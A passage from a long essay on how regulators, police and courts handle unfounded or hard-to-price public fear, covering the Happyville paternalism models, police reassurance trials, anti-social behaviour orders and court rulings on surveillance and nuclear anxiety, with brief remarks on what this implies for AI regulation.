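The economists François Salanié and Nicolas Treich doubt that the residents could realistically be persuaded, even eventually, which weakens the case for a director simply waiting until they are. In *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (2005), they treat disagreement as a fundamental feature of risks and suggest that authorities may fail to resolve it because they lack credibility.

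In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) therefore ask what a benevolent director should do while the disagreement lasts. A "populist" director maximises social welfare using the citizens' beliefs, and a "paternalist" director does so using his own. They find that the populist invests in cleaning the water, and that the paternalist may do so too, even though he is sure the water is clean, because he has to allow for how citizens respond.

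Suppose, for example, that each resident's $1,000 consists of $500 for the cancers she thinks the treatment would prevent, $300 she would save on bottled water, and $200 for relief from worry.

1. The paternalist thinks that the water causes no cancer, so he gives no weight to the $500.
2. He can't choose what the residents believe, and they act on their own beliefs. Each spends $300 a year on bottles that, in his view, protect her from nothing, so the town wastes $300,000 a year.
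3. If a treatment plant would persuade them to go back to the tap, it would save the $300,000. He can count that saving without accepting any of their beliefs about cancer, and even without counting their fear.
4. He therefore builds the plant if it costs less than $300,000 a year. Had the residents agreed with him from the start, they would have bought no bottled water and he would have built nothing.

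Compared with a town where everyone knows the facts, the paternalist over-invests. Given what his residents believe, though, he is making the best of a bad situation. The same plant is worth very different amounts depending on what the director counts:

| What the director counts | Annual benefit of the plant |
|---|---|
| Only the cancers that experts expect it to prevent | $0 |
| Money saved on bottled water | $300,000 |
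| Money saved on bottled water and relief from worry | $500,000 |
| Everything the residents would pay for (populist) | $1,000,000 |

If the plant costs $400,000 a year, both the populist and a paternalist who counts fear would build it. At $600,000, only the populist would. Both count fear, and the main difference is that the populist also counts the $500 for imaginary cancers.

How much the bottled water adds to the case for treatment depends on whether frightened people actually buy it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) studied beliefs about tap water in a large, nationally representative sample. People's direct experiences of harm affected their beliefs about the risk more strongly and consistently than other people's experiences that they heard about, and only direct experiences made them more likely to drink bottled water. People in a town could therefore be quite frightened by what they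 have heard and still drink from the tap. In that case, the paternalist's argument about wasted money would be weak, and most of the case for treatment would rest on the fear itself.

Disagreement also does not always lead a paternalist to spend more. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, a more general analysis of the problem, finds that the effect on policy often depends on how far apart the two sets of beliefs are, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. It also identifies the conditions under which a wider gap always makes the regulator do less. In a hypothetical town with a dangerous well, residents might refuse to drink from the tap even after the water was treated. A treatment plant would then prevent few illnesses, so a paternalist would have less reason to build it than if the residents trusted him.

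All of this assumes that the director has good grounds for his own belief. In Happyville, a little doubt hardly matters, because a 1% chance that the residents were right about cancer would add only $5,000 (1% of $500,000) to the benefits. But if the ten assessors had split evenly and he gave each side a 50% chance, he would add $250,000 and could no longer call the fear unfounded. Experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree far more than Portney's ten assessors do. The models are therefore a better guide to narrower fears about AI that tests can check, such as the fear that a particular medical system misses more tumours than doctors do.

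### A treatment plant or an information campaign

A larger town shows how the choice between safety spending and information can turn on trust. It has 10,000 residents, and fear of the water costs each of them the equivalent of $200 a year, or $2,000,000 altogether. A treatment plant would cost $600,000 a year. It would halve the fear, which is worth $1,000,000, and prevent $10,000 worth of real harm:

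$1,000,000 + $10,000 − $600,000 = $410,000

Reducing fear accounts for 99% of the plant's benefits. Without that benefit, the town would be paying $600,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm, so a rule requiring the plant would be a reassurance rule even though the plant makes the water slightly safer.

An information campaign would cost $100,000. If it removed 30% of the fear, the benefit would be $600,000 and the net gain $500,000, more than the plant's. If distrust reduced its effect to 10%, the benefit would be $200,000 and the net gain $100,000, less than the plant's. The two options have equal net gains when the campaign removes 25.5% of the fear.

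A director who had to choose one option without knowing how well the campaign would work would need to be at least 77.5% sure of the better result before choosing it. But he could also run the campaign first and then decide about the plant. Suppose the plant would still halve whatever fear remained. After a successful campaign, $1,400,000 of fear would remain, and halving it would add $110,000 to the net gain, for a total of $610,000. After a disappointing campaign, the plant would add $310,000, for a total of $410,000, the same as from the plant alone. On these figures, trying the campaign first would leave the town at least as well off as building only the plant, as long as the delay cost little. If the campaign removed more than 41% of the fear, the town could skip the plant.

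The calculation leaves out the possibility that a campaign increases fear. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about a local hazard. In two of three experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. An official who presents evidence at a hostile public meeting could therefore leave residents more frightened than before.

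The American government's plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows that reassurance can fail badly outside an experiment. According to *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations*, the plan's proponents disregarded the feelings of the people it would affect, and the project reached a stalemate, with public distrust outweighing the experts' assurances of safety. This suggests that 10% might be an optimistic figure for a campaign by an agency that people already dislike, though it doesn't show that the assurances caused the distrust.

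### Rewarding alarm

If agencies pay to relieve fear, people who profit from a remedy have a reason to spread fear. Suppose a plant for the larger town would cost $1,500,000 a year instead of $600,000. With fear valued at $200 a head, the plant would have a net cost of $490,000 a year. If the manufacturer's advertisements doubled the fear to $400 a head, the same plant would have a net benefit of $510,000 a year, although the water hadn't changed. Politicians and campaign groups could exploit the calculation in the same way.

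Leaving fear out of the analysis wouldn't remove this incentive, because frightened residents also pressure officials directly, as they do in Happyville. Counting fear also shows the damage that alarmists do. The advertisements would cost the town an extra $2,000,000 a year in fear, and an agency that prices fear could use that figure to justify correcting them. But the residents bear this cost, and the manufacturer doesn't.

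Refusing to pay to relieve unfounded fear, like refusing to pay ransoms, may protect people in future by reducing the incentive to frighten them, but it abandons those who are suffering now. This seems defensible when someone is plainly manufacturing the fear to sell the remedy, and much less so when nobody is. An agency could also value fear at the level measured before anyone proposed the project, which would make late scare campaigns less profitable.

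### Finding a price

Fear is also much harder to price than a medical bill. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey about a chemical in plastic bottles, weedkiller residues and traces of prescription drugs. People said they would pay inordinate amounts to reduce these risks even when they weren't sure they were exposed. Probability neglect makes the problem worse. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* concludes that people facing very unlikely but frightening losses favour precautions that no plausible calculation of expected utility would justify.

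This evidence counts most heavily against the populist's method, which measures benefit by willingness to pay for protection. Adler's fear-days avoid part of the problem, though probably not all of it, because interviewers would ask people to price a day of anxiety rather than clean water. A headache feels much the same whatever one believes about its cause, but a day spent fearing cancer is hard to imagine without thinking about cancer, so respondents may well add something to their price for the disease itself.

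But an agency may not need an exact price. The $600,000 plant is worth building if fear costs each resident more than $118 a year. If careful interviews gave estimates from $150 to $400, the agency could go ahead without knowing which was right. If they ranged from $20 to $300, it could not tell whether the plant was worth building. A campaign that removed 30% of the fear would be safer, since it pays for itself at any price above about $33. In either case, entering zero because nobody knows the price would be a mistake, since zero is also an estimate and almost certainly too low.

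### Confirming the fear

Residents may take the treatment plant as evidence of danger. Officials who say the water is harmless but spend $600,000 a year cleaning it seem to be hiding something, especially to people who already distrust them. In the example, the plant has to remove at least 29.5% of the fear to cover its costs. It could easily fall short if it frightened some residents who had never worried about their water.

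Refusing to act can also look suspicious. Experiments by Sandman and colleagues suggest that visible conflict between citizens and officials raises perceived risk, so giving residents the plant they have asked for might calm them by ending the argument. But those experiments tested readers' reactions to invented stories and didn't follow a town that got its plant. A director could make the plant look less like an admission of danger by letting residents vote on it and pay for it through their water bills, so that it was plainly their choice.

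The town would find it harder to avoid mixed messages if it both ran the campaign and built the plant. The $610,000 gain from doing both assumes that the plant halves the fear that remains after the campaign, and that the people the campaign persuaded stay calm when construction starts. If building the plant brought back all the fear the campaign had removed, and the plant then halved the total, the town would have wasted the $100,000 it spent on the campaign. It would gain $310,000, less than from the plant alone.

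## What happened when police set out to reduce the fear of crime

Police forces in the United States and Britain have run programmes to make residents feel safer, and researchers have measured both fear and crime before and after them. The programmes mostly improved people's opinion of the police and made them feel a little safer. They did less to reduce worry about particular crimes, and their effect on crime varied from place to place.

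### From by-product to target

Police long treated fear as a by-product of crime. As crime rose in American cities in the 1960s and 1970s, social scientists looked for ways to help the police solve more crimes and make more arrests. *Broken Windows* (Kelling and Wilson, 1982) says the researchers assumed this would make citizens less fearful.

In Britain, falling crime did not reassure the public. The British Crime Survey, a large household survey, showed crime falling from 1995 onwards, but two-thirds of respondents in 2002/03 thought it had risen over the previous two years. Police called this mismatch the "reassurance gap". The Home Office (2009), Britain's interior ministry, still complained years later that crime had fallen considerably but the public believed the opposite. If reducing crime doesn't calm people, a government that wants to do so has to try something else.

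In *German Policy on Public Perceptions of Safety*, a statement published by the EU's crime prevention network (EUCPN) some time after 1999, German officials describe making the public feel safer as a major task of crime policy. They argue that fear keeps people away from theatres, concerts and restaurants in the evening, so policy must consider the perceived threat "even if the actual crime situation and its subjective perception widely diverge". They propose remedies including police at crime hotspots and better urban design.

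*Living a life in security and freedom*, a later report by the German federal government's Gut leben in Deutschland, claims less for policy, which it says has only an "indirect effect" on how safe people feel. It also reports that women in Germany fear crime more than men do, although the police counted 611,000 male victims and 414,000 female victims in 2018. These counts don't prove that women are too afraid. Kelling and Wilson point out that elderly people become victims less often partly because they stay behind locked doors, and the same may be true of women who avoid going out at night.

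### What "worried about crime" means

Researchers usually measure fear of crime by asking people how safe they feel, or would feel, walking alone in their neighbourhood after dark. In Germany in 2017, eight in ten respondents answered "fairly safe" or "very safe". Critics object that the question doesn't mention crime, is vague about the area and mixes an emotion with an estimate of risk. Some respondents also never take such a walk, so they can only say how they would feel.

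Other questions ask how worried people are about crimes such as burglary and robbery, but not how often they worry. Someone can truthfully call herself "fairly worried" about burglary without having thought about it for months. Gray, Jackson and Farrall (2008), in *Reassessing the fear of crime*, therefore examined new questions in the 2003–04 British Crime Survey about actual episodes of worry. *Fear of crime or anxiety about a rapidly changing society?* (2008) summarises research from which Stephen Farrall and Jonathan Jackson concluded that everyday worry about crime in England and Wales was much rarer than earlier surveys had suggested. They also concluded that in high-crime areas it was often a regular experience that made life worse, while people with more sheltered lives tended to feel a vague unease that also expressed concern about how society was changing.

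*Functional and dysfunctional fear of crime in inner Sydney*, a telephone survey of 409 people, found a similar gap. Fewer than half of respondents worried about crime at all, and 13% worried about some type of crime at least weekly.

The difference matters to any agency that wants to price fear by the day, as Adler proposes. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults say they are worried about crime. If the agency assumes they worry every day, it will count 146,000 days of fear a year. If 130 of them worry once a week and the other 270 once a month, the true figure is 10,000.

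### Foot patrol in Newark

In the 1970s New Jersey paid its cities to move police officers from cars to walking beats. Many police chiefs were sceptical, because an officer on foot is slow to answer calls. The Police Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, tested the idea in Newark from February 1978 to January 1979.

*The Newark Foot Patrol Experiment* (Pate, 1981) reports that researchers grouped eight beats that already had regular foot patrols into four pairs and chose at random which beat in each pair would lose its patrol. *Neighborhood*, the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's summary of the study, adds that they matched the beats in each pair by numbers of homes and other premises, and that police also started patrols in four areas that had never had them.

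Residents noticed the patrols, felt safer and thought crime had fallen. Residents of areas with added patrols also cut back more on measures to protect themselves. But the patrols had no significant effect on recorded crime, arrests or the number of people who said they had been victims, apart from a fall in one kind of theft. The US Justice Department's abstract of the study, *Newark Foot Patrol Experiment* (1981), reports that shopkeepers noticed no increase in patrols and thought crime was getting worse, probably because officers walked the beats mainly at night, when the shops were shut. Police layoffs towards the end of the experiment also affected shopkeepers more than residents.

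Four pairs of beats are too few to support firm conclusions. If foot patrol had no effect, the beat that kept its patrol would still do better in all four pairs in one of every 16 experiments. Researchers usually want that chance to be no more than one in 20 before they call a result significant, so a comparison of the paired beats alone could not have met that standard even if all four had favoured foot patrol. Interviewing many residents on each beat helps, but neighbours are affected by the same local events, so their answers aren't independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that foot patrol can't reduce crime, and only somewhat better evidence that it reduces fear.

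### Were the residents fooled?

Foot patrol in Newark left crime unchanged but made people feel safer, so a sceptic could call it security theatre. George Kelling, who had worked on the Newark study, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed. They wrote that the citizens of Newark "were not fooled at all".

They argue that people in cities fear not only crime but also being bothered by drunks, beggars and rowdy teenagers, whom foot patrol officers kept in check. In one housing project, residents said the most dangerous spot was a place where young people gathered to drink and play music, although no crime had ever occurred there. On this view, the patrols reduced a real hazard that crime statistics leave out. That is plausible, but Kelling's evidence came from many hours of walking with officers, not from a count of unpleasant encounters with and without patrols.

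Their more famous argument is that disorder eventually leads to crime:

1. Someone breaks a window and nobody repairs it, which signals that nobody cares.
2. Adults stop scolding rowdy children, litter builds up and people drink in the street.
3. Residents conclude that violent crime is rising, even if it isn't, so they go out less and avoid one another.
4. Robbers and drug dealers notice that nobody is likely to intervene, and they move in.

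If this is right, fear is one of the causes of crime, and calming people could make them safer by bringing them back onto the streets. Kelling and Wilson cite an experiment in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo left a car with its hood up in the Bronx and another in Palo Alto, California. Vandals attacked the Bronx car within ten minutes. Nobody touched the Palo Alto car for more than a week. Then Zimbardo smashed part of it with a sledgehammer, and passers-by joined in. The experiment can show that damage invites more damage, but it did not test whether frightened residents attract robbers, and the case for reducing fear depends on that. The Newark residents did feel safer. Crime did not measurably fall within the year, though any effect on crime might take longer.

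*Broken Windows* also describes how officers kept order. One officer, called Kelly in the essay, let drunks sit on the stoops but not lie down. He questioned strangers who loitered and sent them on their way if he didn't like their answers. The essay concedes that some of what he did would probably not have survived a legal challenge. The regulars on the street helped make these rules and seem to have liked them, but nobody asked the strangers what they thought.

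### Signal crimes and the British trial

Police in Surrey, a county south-west of London, asked researchers at the local university to explain the reassurance gap. Martin Innes, who led the research, developed the "signal crimes" perspective. It holds that some crimes and disorders affect how safe people feel more than others do, because people treat them as signals of danger. If so, police who want to reduce fear should find out which incidents alarm local people and deal with those, even when they are legally minor. The idea resembles the signal value that Kasperson and colleagues describe for accidents, but applies to neighbourhood incidents.

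The National Reassurance Policing Programme tested this kind of policing in 16 English wards from October 2003, with £5 million from the Home Office. Local officers became more visible, asked residents what bothered them, and worked with other public services to fix it. In one ward, they concentrated on vandalism, litter and nuisance by young people.

*An evaluation of the impact of the National Reassurance Policing Programme* (Tuffin, Morris and Poole, 2006) compared six of the wards with similar areas that did not take part. Interviewers telephoned about 200 people in each area, then called the same people a year later.

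| Share of respondents who | Trial areas, before | Trial areas, after | Comparison areas, before | Comparison areas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| felt safe walking alone after dark | 50% | 51% | 57% | 54% |
| thought local crime had fallen | 12% | 27% | 11% | 15% |
| thought local crime had risen | 20% | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| thought the local police did a good or excellent job | 41% | 56% | 44% | 47% |
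| had been victims of certain crimes | 42% | 32% | 38% | 32% |

The programme most clearly improved opinions of the police. Feelings of safety barely rose, and the programme's advantage came mostly from a decline in the comparison areas. Of eight questions about worry, only the one about attacks by strangers showed a significant benefit. With eight independent questions and a one-in-20 threshold for significance, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 34%. Answers to such questions are related, so the true figure would differ, but one significant result in eight is not strong evidence that the programme reduced worry.

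Only two wards showed a significant improvement in feeling safe after dark. In Ingol, Lancashire, the share who felt safe rose from 39% to 44%, while in the comparison area it fell from 70% to 63%. Areas that start so far apart may move closer together even without police action. The result in New Parks, Leicestershire, is more convincing because both areas started at 41%, and the trial area rose to 45% while the other fell to 34%.

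The crime results were also mixed. Recorded crime fell by 12% in Ingol and 19% in Burghfield, in the Thames Valley, while it rose by about a quarter in their comparison areas. In Ash Wharf, Surrey, it rose by 2%, while it fell by 38% in the comparison area. Tuffin and colleagues could link the drop in vandalism in Ingol to specific police work, because the monthly figures fell soon after that work began. They found no such link for the fall in burglary in one ward or in vehicle theft in another.

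They nevertheless concluded that a national programme could be expected to reduce crime and make people feel safer. The government had announced its plans for neighbourhood policing while the trials were still running. The Police Foundation's *Neighbourhood policing* (2017), from a British think tank with the same name as the American one, dates the national roll-out to 2005, and the Home Office published the evaluation in January 2006. Tuffin and colleagues could not compare the programme's costs and benefits either, partly because there was no agreed figure for the cost of fear of crime. They also warned that they had not tested the signal crimes perspective. Targeting what residents complained about seems to have helped, but that doesn't show that those particular incidents had frightened them.

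### Can visible police make people more afraid?

In the British trial, confidence improved most among people who thought the police made an effort to find out their views, saw regular foot patrols and noticed fewer teenagers hanging around. Seeing more officers was not enough to change people's minds. Similarly, in earlier American trials in Newark and Houston, reported in 1987, the best results came from programmes that kept officers in close and frequent contact with residents.

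That contact might also alarm people. In a dissertation on foot patrol in Flint, Michigan, Hale followed a panel of mostly older women who owned their homes and had lived in the city for about 30 years. They were more fearful in the third year of the programme than in the first. One explanation she offers is that officers had taught them about problems they might not otherwise have noticed. An officer who advises someone to fit a stronger lock also implies that somebody might break in. Fear could have risen for other reasons, though, such as the job losses in the city's car industry at the time.

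Foot patrol can reduce crime when police concentrate it where violence is worst. In Philadelphia in summer 2009, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned foot patrols by more than 200 officers among 60 violent hotspots and found a significant fall in violence after 12 weeks. Piza found in *Saturation foot patrol in a high violence area* that intensive patrols in Newark itself reduced murders, shootings and other street violence, although that study was not randomized.

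These patrols differ from the ones that reassured Newark's residents in the 1970s, when officers walked ordinary beats in order to be seen. Tuffin and colleagues, summarising earlier reviews, list targeted foot patrol as effective against crime but with an unknown effect on worry. A police chief may therefore have to choose between sending officers to a few dangerous corners and sending them where most voters will see them.

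### Fear that is useful

Some fear is useful, though all of these programmes treated it as something to reduce. For *Functional fear and public insecurities about crime*, Jackson and Gray (2010) surveyed Londoners to find out how much fear is useful. They distinguished dysfunctional worry, which erodes people's quality of life, from functional worry. They counted worry as functional if people took precautions, the precautions made them feel safer, and neither the worry nor the precautions made their lives worse. About a quarter of those who said they were worried about crime met all three conditions.

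So if 1,000 people in a district are worried, about 250 are coping well. A campaign that calmed everyone might do those 250 no good, and it would leave them more exposed to crime if they stopped locking their windows. The survey recorded whether precautions made people feel safer, not whether they prevented crime, so someone who trusts a useless lock could still count as functionally worried. It therefore can't show how much more exposed they would be.

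*Public Concern About Crime*, from the British think tank Civitas, goes further and argues that people were not worried enough. Recorded robberies rose from 25,000 in 1983 to 108,000 in the year to March 2003, while the share of people who were very worried about mugging fell from 20%. Civitas blames this partly on government campaigns against the fear of crime, which it thinks taught people to tolerate bad behaviour. The figures don't show that the campaigns had any effect, but they do show that a fall in fear is not always good news. Civitas wants people to be more alarmed so that they will confront bad behaviour, while Kelling and Wilson want residents to be less afraid for much the same reason. Both seem to want more of what Jackson and Gray call functional worry.

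### Making people answer for the fear they cause

A government can reduce fear through taxpayer-funded patrols or by restricting the people who cause it, as Kelly did when he moved strangers along. Peter Ramsay, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Insecurity State* (2012) that British criminal law increasingly took the second approach.

Ramsay observes that criminal law has always made people feel safer, but mostly as a side effect of enforcing laws against acts such as murder and theft. In the 1990s, Parliament began to protect the feeling of security directly. His main example is the anti-social behaviour order (ASBO), created in 1998. A court could impose one on anyone whose behaviour had caused or was likely to cause others "harassment, alarm or distress". The order might ban the person from a street or from meeting certain friends, and breaking it was a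 crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Ramsay sees the underlying wrong as a failure to reassure. People who behaved as if they did not care whether others felt safe became a threat for the court to control, and became criminals if they disobeyed it. He finds the same logic in laws that punish people for possessing things or making preparations long before they have hurt anyone. He traces it to "vulnerable autonomy", his term for the idea that people can't run their own lives if they are afraid of those around them, so everyone owes everyone else some reassurance. He finds this idea in several of the political theories that influenced British governments of the period.

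Ramsay thinks these laws show a weak state, though many critics saw them as the work of an overbearing one. A confident government assumes that its laws already make ordinary citizens secure, whereas these laws rest on the assumption that ordinary citizens are insecure and need their neighbours to reassure them. Parliament replaced the ASBO in 2014 but kept "harassment, alarm or distress" as a test for the new orders.

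One objection to such laws is that they punish people for other people's anxieties. Kelling and Wilson cite a Baltimore survey in which nearly half of respondents said they would cross the street to avoid a single unfamiliar youth. The youth in that example has done nothing wrong. If alarm is enough to justify restrictions, the people most likely to face them are those whom others already distrust. Waldron feared this injustice when he imagined locking up young Muslim men to calm everyone else. The ASBO was less crude, because a court needed evidence of behaviour and had to disregard conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances. But the behaviour only had to be "likely to cause" alarm, so a court could make an order even if nobody had been frightened.

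Defenders reply that fear restricts freedom too. Someone who doesn't dare to leave her flat after dark has lost much of the use of her city, whether or not anyone would have attacked her. Prime Minister Tony Blair, whose government created the ASBO, told Parliament in September 2001 that the most basic liberty was to go about one's business free from fear or terror. This argument is a good reason to treat her fear as a serious harm, but it doesn't show that the youth should be restricted to relieve it, any more than the fear in Happyville showed that the company should pay damages. The case for restricting him is much stronger if he has been shouting threats at her door than if she dislikes the look of him, and a test based on alarm alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

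### From crime to rarer hazards

Researchers who study other fears can use many of these methods. They can ask how often people worry and what they do about it, instead of relying on a general question. They have already adapted Jackson and Gray's distinction to worry about catching COVID-19. They can also measure fear separately from trust. Compared with areas outside the trial, the British programme raised confidence in the police by 12 percentage points but the share of people who felt safe after dark by only about five. Worry about most crimes fell in the trial areas, but Tuffin and colleagues found similar falls elsewhere. Without that comparison, the police could have claimed the credit. Such comparisons are harder to make for a law that covers a whole country, such as one on AI, because it leaves no comparison areas within it.

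Some measures can also calm one person and frighten another, as police facial recognition does, so an average may hide two opposite reactions.

The crime count is the hardest part of the trial to transfer to AI regulation. Ingol, a single ward, logged 1,930 incidents of anti-social behaviour in the year before the trial and 1,672 in the year that followed, enough to show that the fall was probably not luck. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%, and a rule that halved the danger would raise it only to 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked.

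Residents can also check reassurance about crime against their own experience. Before the trial, 41% of the people surveyed in Ingol reported having been victims of crime, so anyone who told them they had nothing to fear would soon have lost their trust. If a regulator wrongly reassures people about a rare catastrophe, they may not find out until it happens. A Londoner who worries about burglary can also buy a better lock, but someone who worries about losing control of AI can do little at home, so her worry is less likely to be useful unless it leads her to vote, campaign or write to her representative.

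## How courts treat the fear of surveillance and of accidents

Police can try to calm people without deciding whether their fear is a legal injury, but judges must decide that when frightened people sue. European courts have treated privacy violations as more serious when they make people feel watched. The US Supreme Court has held that fear of surveillance alone cannot support a lawsuit and that fear of a nuclear accident is not an environmental effect. The two traditions differ more over what people must prove before a court will consider their fear than over fear itself.

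### Germany's stored phone records

In 2006 the EU required member states to make telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, so that police could use them against serious crime. Germany chose six months. Companies had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long and, for mobile phones, from where. They also had to log emails and internet connections, but not what people wrote or which websites they visited.

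In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010*, the German Federal Constitutional Court called the storage of telecommunications records a particularly serious interference with the privacy of telecommunications. The records covered nearly everyone, whether or not they had done anything suspicious. Anyone who analysed them could work out a person's friendships, politics and movements. Somebody might abuse the records, and they could also draw innocent people into an investigation, for example because those people had been near a particular phone mast at a particular time. The court's last reason was psychological. People don't notice that a company is storing their data, and they don't know which authority knows what about them, only that it may be a great deal. The court thought this could leave them with a "diffuse and alarming feeling of being watched" and make them afraid to exercise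 their rights.

German courts judge such a law by a four-part proportionality test. The law must have a legitimate purpose, help achieve it, use the mildest means that would work equally well, and not burden people out of proportion to that purpose. Data retention passed the first three parts, and the feeling of being watched counted only in the fourth, as one of several things that made the burden heavier. The judges still agreed unanimously that six months of retention could be constitutional. But because of the heavier burden, the legislature had to provide stronger safeguards, including very secure storage, access only for serious crimes or specific dangers, and approval by a judge. The German law's safeguards were inadequate, so the court struck it down.

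The court also held that the legislature must counteract people's sense of threat by being open about how the state uses their data. The police should normally tell people before obtaining their records, or afterwards if telling them first would defeat the purpose. Being told also lets people challenge the search and have their data deleted. The duty would therefore be worth having even if police letters about phone records reassured nobody, which is possible.

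Two dissenting judges thought the majority had given too much weight to the feeling of being watched. Justice Schluckebier noted that the law was public and that the data stayed with phone companies, which customers already trusted with it. If the companies stored it securely, he saw no objective basis for expecting a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched or punished. Justice Eichberger added that there was no empirical evidence of such an effect. The majority had said only that retention was capable of causing the feeling. Both dissenters still agreed that the law had to protect the data better, because a leak would harm people whether or not they had worried about it.

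### What the feeling added in Luxembourg

The EU directive behind the German law lasted four more years. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged it in the Irish High Court on the basis that it owned and used a mobile phone. In Austria, a regional government and more than 11,000 people brought similar cases. Both countries' courts referred the matter to Luxembourg, where the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) settled it in roughly these steps:

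1. Taken together, the records could reveal people's daily habits, movements and relationships.
2. Making companies keep them therefore interfered with privacy, whether or not the information was sensitive or anyone had suffered any inconvenience.
3. The interference was particularly serious. In a passage that an English judgment, *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, later quoted, the court added that storing and using data without telling people was likely to make them feel under "constant surveillance".
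4. The directive had a legitimate aim, the fight against serious crime and terrorism, and it left the essence of the right to privacy intact because companies did not store the content of messages.
5. It still failed the proportionality test because, in the words of the court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the interference was not "limited to what is strictly necessary".

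The court mentioned the feeling only in the third step, after it had found an interference. The feeling helped show that the interference was serious, and EU judges examine a law more strictly when its interference is more serious. The directive would probably have failed even if nobody had felt watched, since it covered people with no connection to crime and let each member state set the rules on access.

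The court also avoided deciding whether anyone had changed their behaviour. Its adviser, Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón, wrote in his opinion in *Digital Rights Ireland and Seitlinger and Others* that a "vague feeling of surveillance" could have a decisive influence on free expression. He added that the court lacked the material to rule on this. The judges called such an effect "not inconceivable" and decided the case on privacy and data protection instead.

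### Subjective chill and the "certainly impending" test

In the United States, federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the mere existence of an Army programme for gathering information discouraged them from speaking freely. The Supreme Court ruled that a "subjective 'chill'" could not replace a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm.

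The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to electronic surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law had made it easier for the government to monitor foreigners abroad, who no longer had to be suspected agents of a foreign power. American lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued the day it became law. They expected the government to intercept their conversations with clients and sources, and some said they had stopped discussing certain things by phone or email or would have to travel to talk in person.

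By five votes to four, the court ruled that they had no standing. A future injury must be "certainly impending", the majority held, and this one depended on five guesses:

1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would use the 2008 law to do so and not one of its other powers.
3. The special court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance would approve.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
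5. The plaintiffs would be parties to the communications it intercepted.

A chain of events like this can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If the five steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of happening, all five would happen only 33% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 59%, which is likely but far from certain.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the links were much stronger than the majority suggested. The plaintiffs talked to the kind of people the government wanted to hear about. One lawyer, Scott McKay, said that officials had used the older law to intercept 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients. In 2011, the oversight court approved 1,674 of the government's 1,676 applications, and the government withdrew the other two. Breyer argued that if the government was simply doing its job, it would intercept at least some of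 the plaintiffs' conversations.

"At least some" matters because the chance that the government intercepts at least one conversation grows with the number of conversations. If each had a 1% chance of interception, someone who had 500 of them would have a 99% chance of having at least one intercepted. That figure is too high because the chances aren't independent. If the government never targets a lawyer's contacts, it will probably intercept none of her calls. But the majority makes the risk look too low by treating interception as a single event in its chain.

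Breyer also argued that courts don't require certainty. He asked whether judges would turn away homeowners threatened by an unlawful dam because the risk of a flood was only 60%, not 90%. The majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, but said the plaintiffs couldn't show even that.

The plaintiffs also argued that they were already paying to protect themselves. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money on a danger that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, it said, anyone with a reasonable fear could get into court "for the price of a plane ticket". This is a fair worry, and it resembles the problem of rewarding alarm in cost-benefit analysis. But McKay's duty to protect his clients' secrets gave him a reason to take precautions that had nothing to do with winning a lawsuit.

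Because the surveillance was secret, the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was listening to them. The majority would not make the government tell a judge in private, reasoning that a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was a target. Secrecy therefore helped to defeat the claim in Washington, although it had made the interference worse in Luxembourg. The majority said that other people could still challenge the law, such as defendants whom the government prosecuted using intercepted conversations. Less than four months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed documents showing that the agency was using the 2008 law to collect communications from large internet companies.

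### Fear of restarting a reactor

Thirty years earlier, the court had considered a fear whose cause was publicly known. When one reactor at Three Mile Island had an accident in March 1979, the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to keep the second reactor shut until the commission decided whether it was safe. People Against Nuclear Energy, a group of local residents, argued that a restart would itself damage their health. They described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers since the accident, and said that a working reactor would constantly remind them that another accident could happen.

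The commissioners split two to two on whether to consider the residents' psychological distress, and later voted three to two against doing so. The residents relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before taking them. In the D.C. Circuit's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), two of three appeal judges agreed with the residents. They reasoned that the act protects health, which includes psychological health. A presidential commission had found that the accident's major health effect was on the mental health of residents and workers. To avoid making agencies study every worry, the judges distinguished "mere dissatisfactions" with a policy from post-traumatic anxiety with physical symptoms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected that distress was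 hard to quantify, but the act expressly requires agencies to find ways of considering values not yet quantified.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The justices accepted that psychological health could count, but held that an effect must have a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would release warm water and a little radiation, and the commission had studied both. The restart also created a risk, and the residents' perception of that risk made them ill. The court said this causal chain was too long because a risk is "unrealized in the physical world". Justice Brennan added that distress arising directly from what people saw or heard might be different.

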